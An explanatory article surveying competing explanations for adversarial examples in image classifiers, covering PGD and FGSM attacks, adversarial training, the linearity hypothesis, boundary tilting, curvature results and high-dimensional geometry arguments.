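# Why adversarial examples exist: the competing explanations and how students are taught them

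## What adversarial examples are and how they were first explained, up to 2013

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually by a small amount, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases come from image recognition. In *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial at a 2018 machine-learning conference, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph that a neural network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. They multiply a pattern of noise by 0.005 and add it to the photograph, and the network labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person.

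Researchers have found adversarial examples for many kinds of models, and since 2013 they have disagreed about the cause. Meanwhile, the explanation that lecturers and textbook authors give students has changed.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write one of the 2013 papers that reported the effect. He now prefers a wider definition that covers any input designed to cause a mistake, however large the change. Theories of why adversarial examples exist mostly concern the older, narrower sense, in which the change is small.

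### The basic vocabulary

A classifier is a function that takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on an input x whose correct label is y. It is near zero when the classifier gives y a high probability and grows as that probability falls.

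Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which gives how fast the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. It adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, which gives how fast the loss would change with each pixel. The attacker then adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

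The perturbation, written δ, is the change added to the input. A norm measures its size, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use. The two most important norms are L∞, the largest change to any one pixel, and L2, the ordinary straight-line distance. In a greyscale image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives 1 under both norms, so it is the larger change under L∞ but the smaller one under L2.

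The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits of this size, Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in L2, while random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel had an L2 norm of 4.8, even though it left a 4 clearly recognisable. In L∞, the noise measures only 0.3, while digits of different classes are at least 0.76 apart (he left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s). He therefore argued for using L∞ on images, and most of the research does.

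Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test inputs for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. Nobody can check every perturbation, so researchers run several strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A published figure is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower. In the same paper, one ordinarily trained network correctly classified 94.78% of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but its robust accuracy was 0% when each pixel value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255.

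### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard way to search for a bad perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attack starts at a random point within the budget around the original image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image and moves every pixel by a fixed amount α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Then comes the projection: any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the edge of the permitted range. The attack repeats these moves a set number of times. In symbols, with Π for the pulling back,

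x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ].

For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps. A pixel that began at 100 can therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it stands at 107 and the gradient sends it up again, it reaches 109 and the projection returns it to 108. (The older fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes one step of size ε and stops.)

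PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the budget. The same researchers restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for each of several test images, and it kept ending at nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that an attack using only gradients will seldom do much better.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, and goes on to the next batch. The aim is to solve

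min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

which is a search for the worst perturbation nested inside a search for parameters that withstand it. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem justifies the update: the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but in the experiments the worst-case loss fell steadily all the same.

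### Two discoveries in 2013

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than the term "adversarial example". Mądry and Kolter list work going back to 2004, and the early targets were linear spam filters, which add up a weight for each suspicious word. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, Biggio and Roli write that the idea that nonlinear classifiers might be harder to evade was gaining ground around 2013.

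In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) tested that hope. The paper appeared at a conference in 2013, and they put it online four years later. Their attack followed the gradient of the classifier's output and projected the result back whenever it left the permitted region, which makes it a recognisable forerunner of PGD. The main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting about 100 keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to such a file but can hardly remove any. Against a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary), adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade detection.

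Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool, because their output was nearly flat far from the boundary and the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the file towards known harmless files, the attack fooled the networks too. The plain gradient attack worked almost as well without direct access to the detector, using a copy trained on 100 samples labelled by querying the original.

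Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached the phenomenon from another side in December of that year. Security was not their subject. They were studying the large image classifiers that had just become successful, among them AlexNet, the network whose 2012 results on the ImageNet photograph collection had set off the deep-learning boom. For an image x and a wrong label l of their choosing, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that made the network answer l. The exact problem is too hard, so they minimised

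c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

with a standard optimiser, keeping all pixels between 0 and 1 and searching for a suitable weight c. It succeeded on every image they tried, in every network. For AlexNet the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two grey levels out of 255, and the examples they printed all came out as "ostrich".

This was puzzling because the networks classified almost all new images correctly, yet made mistakes very close to every one of them. Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" in the input space. On this account, the pockets are so rare that a test set almost never contains a point from one, but so finely scattered that one lies near virtually every test image, much as there is a rational number arbitrarily close to any real number.

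*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), by Tanay and Griffin, turns the analogy with rational numbers into a classifier. Its task is to tell positive numbers from negative ones, and it gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so measured accuracy is perfect, yet there are errors arbitrarily close to every input. This shows that the analogy is coherent, but it doesn't explain why training a network on photographs would produce such a classifier.

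The usual answer, that deep networks are so nonlinear that their decision regions are riddled with holes, owes more to later readers than to the 2013 paper. Szegedy and colleagues do call a network's output a "highly nonlinear function of its input", and they show that the expected smoothness around training images fails. They stop short of arguing that the nonlinearity makes the pockets, and they admit to having no deep understanding of how often such points occur. Their own stability analysis even points elsewhere. For each of AlexNet's eight weighted layers they computed an upper bound on how much the layer can stretch a small change. The bounds run from 2.75 to 11, and multiplied together they come to roughly 790,000. But the rectifier, the nonlinear operation in these layers, cannot stretch distances at all. Whatever stretching the layers do comes from the weight matrices, which are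 linear. (A large bound permits instability and does not prove it.)

### Facts that an explanation has to cover

The 2013 experiments already showed that linear models are vulnerable too. This is awkward for the pockets account, because a linear classifier divides the space with flat boundaries and has no room for pockets. Szegedy and colleagues measured the average distortion per pixel that reduced a model's accuracy on MNIST to zero. It was 0.062 for a plain linear classifier, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers each. Very heavy regularisation, which keeps the weights small, raised the linear model's figure to 0.14, but that model misclassified a fifth of the ordinary test digits.

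Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. In one of their comparisons, the adversarial perturbations caused 100% error in the network they were made for, while Gaussian noise of about the same magnitude caused 2.2%, hardly more than the network's error on clean digits. Even when the noise was about sixteen times stronger and a person could barely read the digits, the network still classified about half of them correctly. The contrast does not require a deep network. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), by Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, finds that for a linear classifier with 2,500 input dimensions, random noise has to be at least 15 times as large as an adversarial perturbation to cause errors, and that this ratio grows with the dimension. A theory of adversarial examples therefore has to explain why small changes in particular directions cause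 errors and why random noise so rarely falls along those directions.

Even more strangely, an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Examples made for the first network at minimum strength fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, a weak effect compared with 2.4% for noise. When they scaled the same perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1, the examples fooled the second network 43% of the time, compared with only 2.7% for noise of that size. Later attacks transfer far better. Goodfellow reproduces results from 2016 in which images built to fool four large networks at once reduced a fifth network's accuracy to between 0 and 6%, although those perturbations were bigger, around 17 grey levels per pixel.

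Adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that classifiers built on hand-designed image features gain no protection against examples made on a neural network, though the experiments cover one dataset and one source network, without repeated runs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, warn that the field has lacked a standard way to compare transfer attacks, so transfer rates from different papers may not be comparable. Transfer certainly happens, however, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are accidents of one network's training, because two networks with different accidents should not fail on the same altered image.

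Adversarial training makes networks more resistant to adversarial examples but does not eliminate the problem. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form of it and brought a small network's error on clean digits below 1.2%, from 1.6% with ordinary regularisation, but they did not report whether the network resisted attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, reported that adversarial training cut error under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left it at 86% or more. Mądry and colleagues then found that networks trained on one-step examples with a large perturbation budget had no resistance to PGD. Their own PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10 was 87.3% accurate on clean images and 45.8% accurate under attack, while the same design with ordinary training was 95.2% accurate on clean images.

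Those figures are out of date. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveys the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust one at the same budget has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. That is a great improvement, but the model still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack, while the best ordinary models score 99.5% on the same task without an attack. Researchers separately dispute whether some loss of standard accuracy is unavoidable. Salvatore and colleagues judge that no network yet comes near the robustness of human vision.

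### Where a cause could lie

The cause of adversarial examples may lie in the form of the model, meaning the kind of function that a given design and training method produce. The pockets account is an explanation of this kind, and so is the opposite view, that networks are too linear. The cause may instead lie in the geometry of the input space. An image is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and in such spaces any classifier that errs at all may have an error close to almost every input. A third possibility is that the cause lies in the data, if training images contain patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can overwrite.

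These possibilities imply different remedies. If the form of the model is the cause, a model with a different form trained on the same images should be safe. If geometry is the cause, changing the model's form will not help unless its errors become extremely rare. If the signals are the cause, a model of any form will stay vulnerable as long as training rewards it for using them. The causes may well act together. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that key assumptions behind the geometric theories do not hold in practice, and leaves open how geometry, real data and the design of the classifier jointly produce the effect.

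## The linearity hypothesis, 2014 to 2019

A year after the first reports of adversarial examples in deep learning, three Google researchers, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The usual explanation had been that the networks are extremely nonlinear. By 2016, Tanay and Griffin were already calling linearity the generally accepted explanation, though they rejected it. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) still listed it among the most widely accepted explanations.

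### The dot-product argument

The argument starts with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. For an image x with d pixels and a list of weights w, the output is the dot product w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. A positive output means one class and a negative output the other. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the output becomes

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ.

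Suppose that the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. Every pixel contributes to w·δ separately, so the most damaging choice is to move each one by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative (or the reverse, to push the output down). In symbols, δ = ε·sign(w). Each pixel then contributes ε times the absolute size of its weight, and the output shifts by

w·δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = εmd,

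where m is the mean absolute weight.

For a digit image with 784 pixels, a mean weight of 0.05 and an ε of 0.1, changing one pixel shifts the output by a negligible 0.005, but changing all 784 shifts it by 3.92. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that converts its output s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so an output of 2 means 88% confidence in the correct class. The attack lowers that output to −1.92, which means 87% confidence in the wrong class.

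Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and, when all the weights have the same magnitude, a standard deviation of εm√d = 0.1 × 0.05 × 28 = 0.14. The adversarial shift is √d = 28 times this standard deviation. The argument explains why adversarial perturbations are much more harmful than noise, and why Fawzi and colleagues found that the gap widens with the number of dimensions.

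Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that limiting the change to each pixel does not limit the total effect, because the total grows with the number of pixels. They compared this to "accidental steganography," in which the model responds to a faint signal that lines up with its weights, even when the picture contains much stronger signals.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not a linear function, but over a short distance it may behave almost like one. In that case the loss after a perturbation is roughly the old loss plus a dot product:

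L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓL(θ, x, y).

The gradient now stands where the weights stood, so the same reasoning gives the most damaging perturbation within the budget:

δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

This is FGSM, which needs only one gradient computation, whereas the 2013 attack ran a slow optimiser for every image. For logistic regression, no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more. For a deep network, its effectiveness depends on how accurate the linear approximation is. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore counted its success as evidence for their hypothesis, since an attack derived from linearity should work poorly on a function that is far from linear.

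They had reason to expect it to work, because engineers build networks from nearly linear parts. A rectifier passes positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. Even the older sigmoid units, which flatten at both ends, train best when designers keep them in their nearly linear middle range.

### The experiments of 2014

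Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a softmax classifier (a linear model with one output per digit) to 99.9% on MNIST with ε = 0.25. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so it is visible. The researchers argued that it was acceptable because MNIST pixels in effect record only ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily. A change of 0.007 was enough to make GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, misclassify a photograph.

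They also moved an image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and recorded the score of each of the ten digits. The scores rose and fell in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes ε. If the errors had been confined to tiny pockets, they should have vanished after a slightly longer step.

Broad regions of error also help explain transfer. A perturbation only has to be large enough and point roughly along the gradient, and gradients may be similar in different models. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on one task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, and tested this with examples made on the maxout network. When the softmax classifier also misclassified one of these examples, it gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is strongly nonlinear,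 the figure was 54.3%. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of transfer, but not all of it.

Experiments counted against two rival ideas. The first was that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks. If so, averaging several networks should remove them, but an ensemble of twelve still had 91.1% error on adversarial examples. The second was that a model would resist them if it learned what digits look like as well as how to label them, but such a model had 97.5% error.

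The RBF network was the paper's example of a model that resists adversarial examples. Its units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored centre. It misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits. Goodfellow and colleagues called such networks "naturally immune" in the sense that they have low confidence when they are fooled. This is weak evidence that nonlinearity protects a model, because the network was wrong more than half the time and the only attack tested relies on a linear approximation, which is least accurate for this kind of model.

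Adversarial training gave better results. Clean digits and FGSM examples counted equally in the loss. For the original maxout network, error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. For a larger network, which had overfitted without adversarial training, it fell from 1.14% to an average of 0.782%. Error on FGSM examples fell to 17.9%, though average confidence on the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Accuracy and robustness to this attack both improved, whereas in the later CIFAR-10 experiments stronger adversarial training lowered standard accuracy.

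A linear model has much less to gain from adversarial training. In logistic regression with labels y of +1 or −1, the margin on an image x is y·(w·x + b), where w holds the weights and b is a constant. The worst perturbation of at most ε per pixel reduces every margin by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The model can lower that penalty only by shrinking its weights, which also weakens its response to real differences between digits. A network with a hidden layer can, in principle, keep its output nearly constant around each training image and still give different images different labels.

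### Ease of training and two claims about cause

Nearly linear units are popular because they make networks easy to train, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this linearity also makes the networks easy to fool. "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb," they wrote. They tried to avoid this tradeoff by building deep networks with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, but every version nonlinear enough to resist perturbation had high training error. They hoped better training methods would one day make such models practical. On this account, any loss of accuracy in a robust model comes from the limits of current optimisers and need not be permanent.

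The paper makes two claims about cause that are easy to confuse. Its introduction says that "linear behavior in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples". Its abstract calls the linear nature of neural networks the "primary cause" of their vulnerability. The first claim means that a model can be vulnerable without any complicated nonlinearity, and the softmax classifier supports it. The second claim is much stronger. Supporting it would require evidence that most of the vulnerability of real networks comes from their linear behaviour, and ideally also that making them less linear makes them safer. The success of FGSM is relevant to where the vulnerability comes from, but in 2014 the RBF result was almost the only evidence that reducing linearity makes networks safer.

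### Does a linear model have to be vulnerable?

Tanay and Griffin disputed even the claim that linearity is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. They pointed out that the shift w·δ grows with the number of pixels, but so does the ordinary output w·x, as long as the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio between them, which is what matters, therefore stays constant.

To check this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the dimension by 51, and trained a linear support vector machine at each size to tell 3s from 7s. Both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, the perturbation needed an L2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Both work out to about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions had not made the classifier easier to fool.

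Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) defended a weaker version of the dimension argument in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Before training, engineers usually draw the weights of a unit with d inputs at random with a variance of 1/d, which keeps the size of its output about the same for any d. A typical weight is then around 1/√d, and the adversarial shift grows as d × 1/√d = √d. Going from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels would multiply the shift by about 7 without changing the typical size of the ordinary output. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the square-root growth holds at initialisation for most standard network designs. In their experiments, it persisted after training but faded as regularisation increased.

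The two results are compatible. Enlarging the digits added almost no information, because most of the new pixels were interpolated from their neighbours. A regularised classifier can spread its weight thinly over them. Whether dimension matters therefore depends on how the weights change as dimension increases, but the original derivation treated them as fixed.

Tanay and Griffin's other counterexample is a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can change each of the 5,000 pixels on the right by 0.1, which shifts the classifier's output by about 500. The outputs of the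 two classes are about 5,000 apart, so reaching the boundary takes a shift of about 2,500. The attacker would have to turn the whole right half grey, and a person would then be unsure of the class too.

This model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension are not strictly sufficient for adversarial examples. The 2014 paper also makes a weaker claim, which its derivation supports and which still holds, that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. The toy task lacks a mismatch between the direction in which the classifier is most sensitive and the direction in which the classes differ.

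Tanay and Griffin also doubted that the 2014 examples for linear models were the same phenomenon as those for deep networks. Fooling a linear classifier on MNIST took visible changes, and the perturbation looked roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7. The perturbation for GoogLeNet was far smaller and looked like meaningless noise.

### Boundary tilting

Their alternative starts from the fact that real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. They vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A boundary can separate the classes well where the data lie and still pass very close to the data if it tilts in a direction along which the data barely vary.

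A two-dimensional example shows how a linear classifier can be accurate even when its boundary lies close to the data. One class is at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0). A vertical boundary through the origin classifies both correctly, and each point is at a distance of 1 from it. If the boundary is tilted about the origin by an angle θ of less than 90 degrees, it still classifies every point correctly, but the distance shrinks to cos θ, which is 0.16 at 81 degrees and 0.02 at 89. At these angles, the shortest path across the boundary runs mostly along the second coordinate, which is zero for both classes and so contains no information about the class.

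Tanay and Griffin measured a linear classifier's tilt by its deviation angle, the angle between its weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. When the boundary passes close to the midpoint between the two averages, they also use this angle to measure the strength of the adversarial examples. Tilting the boundary reduces accuracy very little. If the variance along the tilt direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of normally distributed data.

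They argued that overfitting makes a classifier tilt. In the black-and-white task they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably. With regularisation, the support vector machine misclassified some training images and stayed within 3 degrees of the nearest-centroid classifier. Without regularisation, it fitted every training image, including the noise, and tilted by 87 degrees. The adversarial perturbations were then barely visible and looked like random noise, as they do for deep networks, although the classifier was still linear.

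The same pattern appeared on MNIST. Over seven levels of regularisation, the deviation angle ranged from about 4 degrees with the strongest to 83 with the weakest, and test error was lowest in between. Some tilt therefore improves accuracy, but tilting past the point of lowest test error made the classifier more fragile and less accurate on new digits. On this account, part of the vulnerability is a side effect of improving accuracy, and the rest is a defect that better regularisation should remove.

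Tanay and Griffin conjectured that deep networks overfit through some nonlinear form of tilting, but they could not measure it and did not know how to regularise a network against it. Ordinary penalties on large weights are unreliable even for linear models. When Tanay and Griffin first rescaled the digits so that every direction had equal variance, a regularised classifier still had only 1.5% test error, but a perturbation of around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its answer. In *Adversarial Examples, Explained* (2018), an introduction for general readers, Tanay calls high dimension "neither necessary nor sufficient" for adversarial examples and concedes that the simple picture does not apply to modern networks, whose boundaries are too convoluted. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

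Transfer is hard to explain with any account based on overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues had already asked why models that overfit should all make the same mistakes. Tilting may explain the shared mistakes, since models trained on similar images share the same low-variance directions, but the experiments with support vector machines did not test this.

### Robust networks are more linear

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that training a network to resist attack made its loss more linear. If too much linearity were the fault, the training should have made it less linear. They measured the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the image changes, which is zero for a linear function. After they trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples for 20 further passes through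 the data, the curvature around 100 test images dropped sharply.

Attack results fit this finding. When each pixel could change by up to 4/255 of its range, the ordinary network classified 38.0% of images correctly under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. If its loss had been linear within those limits, FGSM would have been the best possible attack and the extra steps would have gained nothing. After adversarial training, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, so the network was much more robust and one linear step was nearly as effective as twenty.

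Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also worked out how curvature helps an attacker. Let g be the gradient of the loss, ν its largest curvature in any direction, and c the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes. If a quadratic function describes the loss well enough, the smallest successful perturbation has an L2 norm of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

When ‖g‖ and c are both 1, this guaranteed distance is close to 1 for curvature near 0. It falls to 0.5 at a curvature of 4 and to 0.2 at a curvature of 40, because a loss that bends upwards reaches the threshold sooner than one that keeps its initial slope.

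Lower curvature might still have been a side effect of adversarial training rather than the source of the robustness. To test this, the researchers trained networks without adversarial examples, adding a penalty for changes in the gradient over a short step. Robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training on the same design. Longer attacks, and one that does not use gradients, did not break a larger network trained this way. However, standard accuracy dropped from 94.9% to 81.2%.

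Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured departures from linearity directly. For a given image, their quantity γ is the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the true loss and its linear approximation:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x) |.

They trained the same CIFAR-10 network against PGD attacks of different lengths. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and the network had 0% robust accuracy against a strong attack. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. Networks trained against a weak attack had learned a jagged, nonlinear loss surface on which a short gradient search fails, but a longer search could still find adversarial examples. This result makes the 2014 evidence for RBF networks look even weaker, because that paper didn't test them against a stronger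 attack.

Training with a penalty on γ produced genuinely robust networks. On ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 4 levels out of 255, Qin and colleagues reached 47.0% robust accuracy, against 39.7% for adversarial training. Training took 7 hours instead of 36, because two gradient steps are enough to find the worst perturbation when the loss is nearly linear. Later papers kept using the idea. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that units with low curvature largely prevent robust accuracy from falling late in training, and *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a linearity penalty to stop fast adversarial training from collapsing. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives robustness guarantees from bounds on curvature.

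### Steepness and linearity

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present their result as contrary to the hypothesis of 2014. It does refute the idea that linearity as such is the fault, and with it the advice to look for more nonlinear models. It does not refute the dot-product argument, as an inequality from Qin and colleagues makes clear. For any perturbation within the budget,

| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ·∇ₓL(x) | + γ(ε, x).

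The first term on the right is the effect that Goodfellow and colleagues described. Its maximum is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is the formula εmd with the gradient in place of the weights. The second term is the departure from linearity. A small γ does not guarantee robustness if the gradient is large, so a robust network needs a loss that is both nearly linear and nearly flat.

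The measurements also concern the loss, whereas the hypothesis concerns the network's outputs. In logistic regression the output is linear, but the loss bends from almost flat to steep near the boundary, and its curvature there is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A linear classifier with large weights therefore has a sharply curved loss, and a penalty on that curvature would shrink the weights. Qin and colleagues similarly show that, for networks with the usual loss functions and under certain approximations, a small γ keeps the gradient term small too. Part of the apparent increase in linearity in robust networks may thus be lower sensitivity.

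A network made of rectifiers is exactly linear within small regions and bends where those regions meet. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, computed every bend in the network's output along the straight line from an image to its FGSM counterpart. The line crossed many regions, and more than a line of equal length in a random direction did (1.36 times as many in the median case, in one comparison of ordinarily trained networks). Networks trained to be robust had up to five times fewer regions along the line.

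Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. They admit that the argument doesn't require the image and adversarial example to be in the same region, since many regions could have nearly the same slope. So they compared the gradients along the line with the gradient at the original image, and found an average error of over 250%. This is strong evidence against treating a network as one linear function across the whole budget, but it is less decisive about why the network misclassifies adversarial examples. FGSM only requires the loss to rise along one fixed direction, and the loss can keep rising that way even when most of the gradient's thousands of entries change.

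Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear part matters a great deal in practice. In their experiments, average gradient size and vulnerability rose and fell together, and penalising large gradients helped even against multi-step attacks. Li and colleagues got less clear results when they trained small MNIST networks with increasingly heavy penalties on the weights, which reduce steepness more than linearity. Under FGSM, the penalties clearly changed the networks' confidence in their answers, but the accuracy curves kept crossing, and Li and colleagues could not attribute the loss of accuracy to linearity.

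Linear behaviour is enough to make some models vulnerable, and it accounts for much of the damage to ordinary deep networks. FGSM alone left the network of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with 38.0% accuracy, while the same design classifies 94.9% of clean images correctly. Calling linearity the primary cause goes too far, because the most resistant networks are more linear than the rest. Steepness fits the evidence better, but it also needs explaining. In the boundary tilting explanation, steepness comes from overfitting. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace it partly to how engineers initialise networks, and they conclude that the vulnerability comes from the classifiers, not the images. In the same year, other researchers used models such as two concentric spheres to argue that any imperfect classifier is vulnerable in high-dimensional space.

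## The high-dimensional geometry accounts, 2018 to 2019

On a high-dimensional sphere, almost all of the surface lies close to the equator. If the sphere has radius 1, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. That is 0.58 in three dimensions but 0.045 in 500. A plane through the centre of the 500-dimensional sphere therefore passes close to nearly every point on it, whichever way the plane faces.

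Suppose that half of the surface is red. In three dimensions, 55% of the surface is either red or within 0.1 of the red half. In n dimensions, the share within a distance ε of a half-sphere is at least

1 − √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

For n = 500, this is 94.8% when ε is 0.1 and more than 99.99% when ε is 0.2. Mathematicians call the effect concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set of non-negligible probability.

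The red region can have any shape, but of all regions with a given area, a cap (a round region centred on a pole) has the least surface within any given distance of it. This is the isoperimetric inequality. On an ordinary sphere, a cap with 1% of the area is a small spot, and the average point is about 1.4 away from it. In 500 dimensions, there is so little surface near the pole that a 1% cap extends to a height of 0.10 above the equator, and the average point is only about 0.10 away. Breaking the cap into scattered patches can only bring it closer to the average point.

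For adversarial examples, the red region is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. If the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere and the classifier gets 1% of them wrong, a typical input is within about 0.10 of an error, whatever the classifier's design or training. On this account, small perturbations fool a model because it makes a few ordinary errors, and in high dimensions nearly every input is close to one of them.

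### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this reasoning on an artificial task. The inputs are points in 500-dimensional space, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the model has to classify each point by its sphere. The researchers could draw unlimited fresh points, and they knew that a perfect classifier exists, because a boundary at radius 1.15 labels every point correctly. With that boundary, moving a point along its sphere never causes an error.

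They trained a network of rectifiers with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It then classified 10 million random points from each sphere without error. They attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point after each step to return it to its own sphere. The altered point keeps its true label and is as ordinary as any test input. From random starting points on the inner sphere, the attack found an error at a mean distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

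These errors lie within the data distribution, which contradicts a popular hypothesis that adversarial examples lie outside the region the data occupy. Several proposed defences depended on that hypothesis. The attack found no errors when the data had fewer than 100 dimensions, but this does not prove that none exist.

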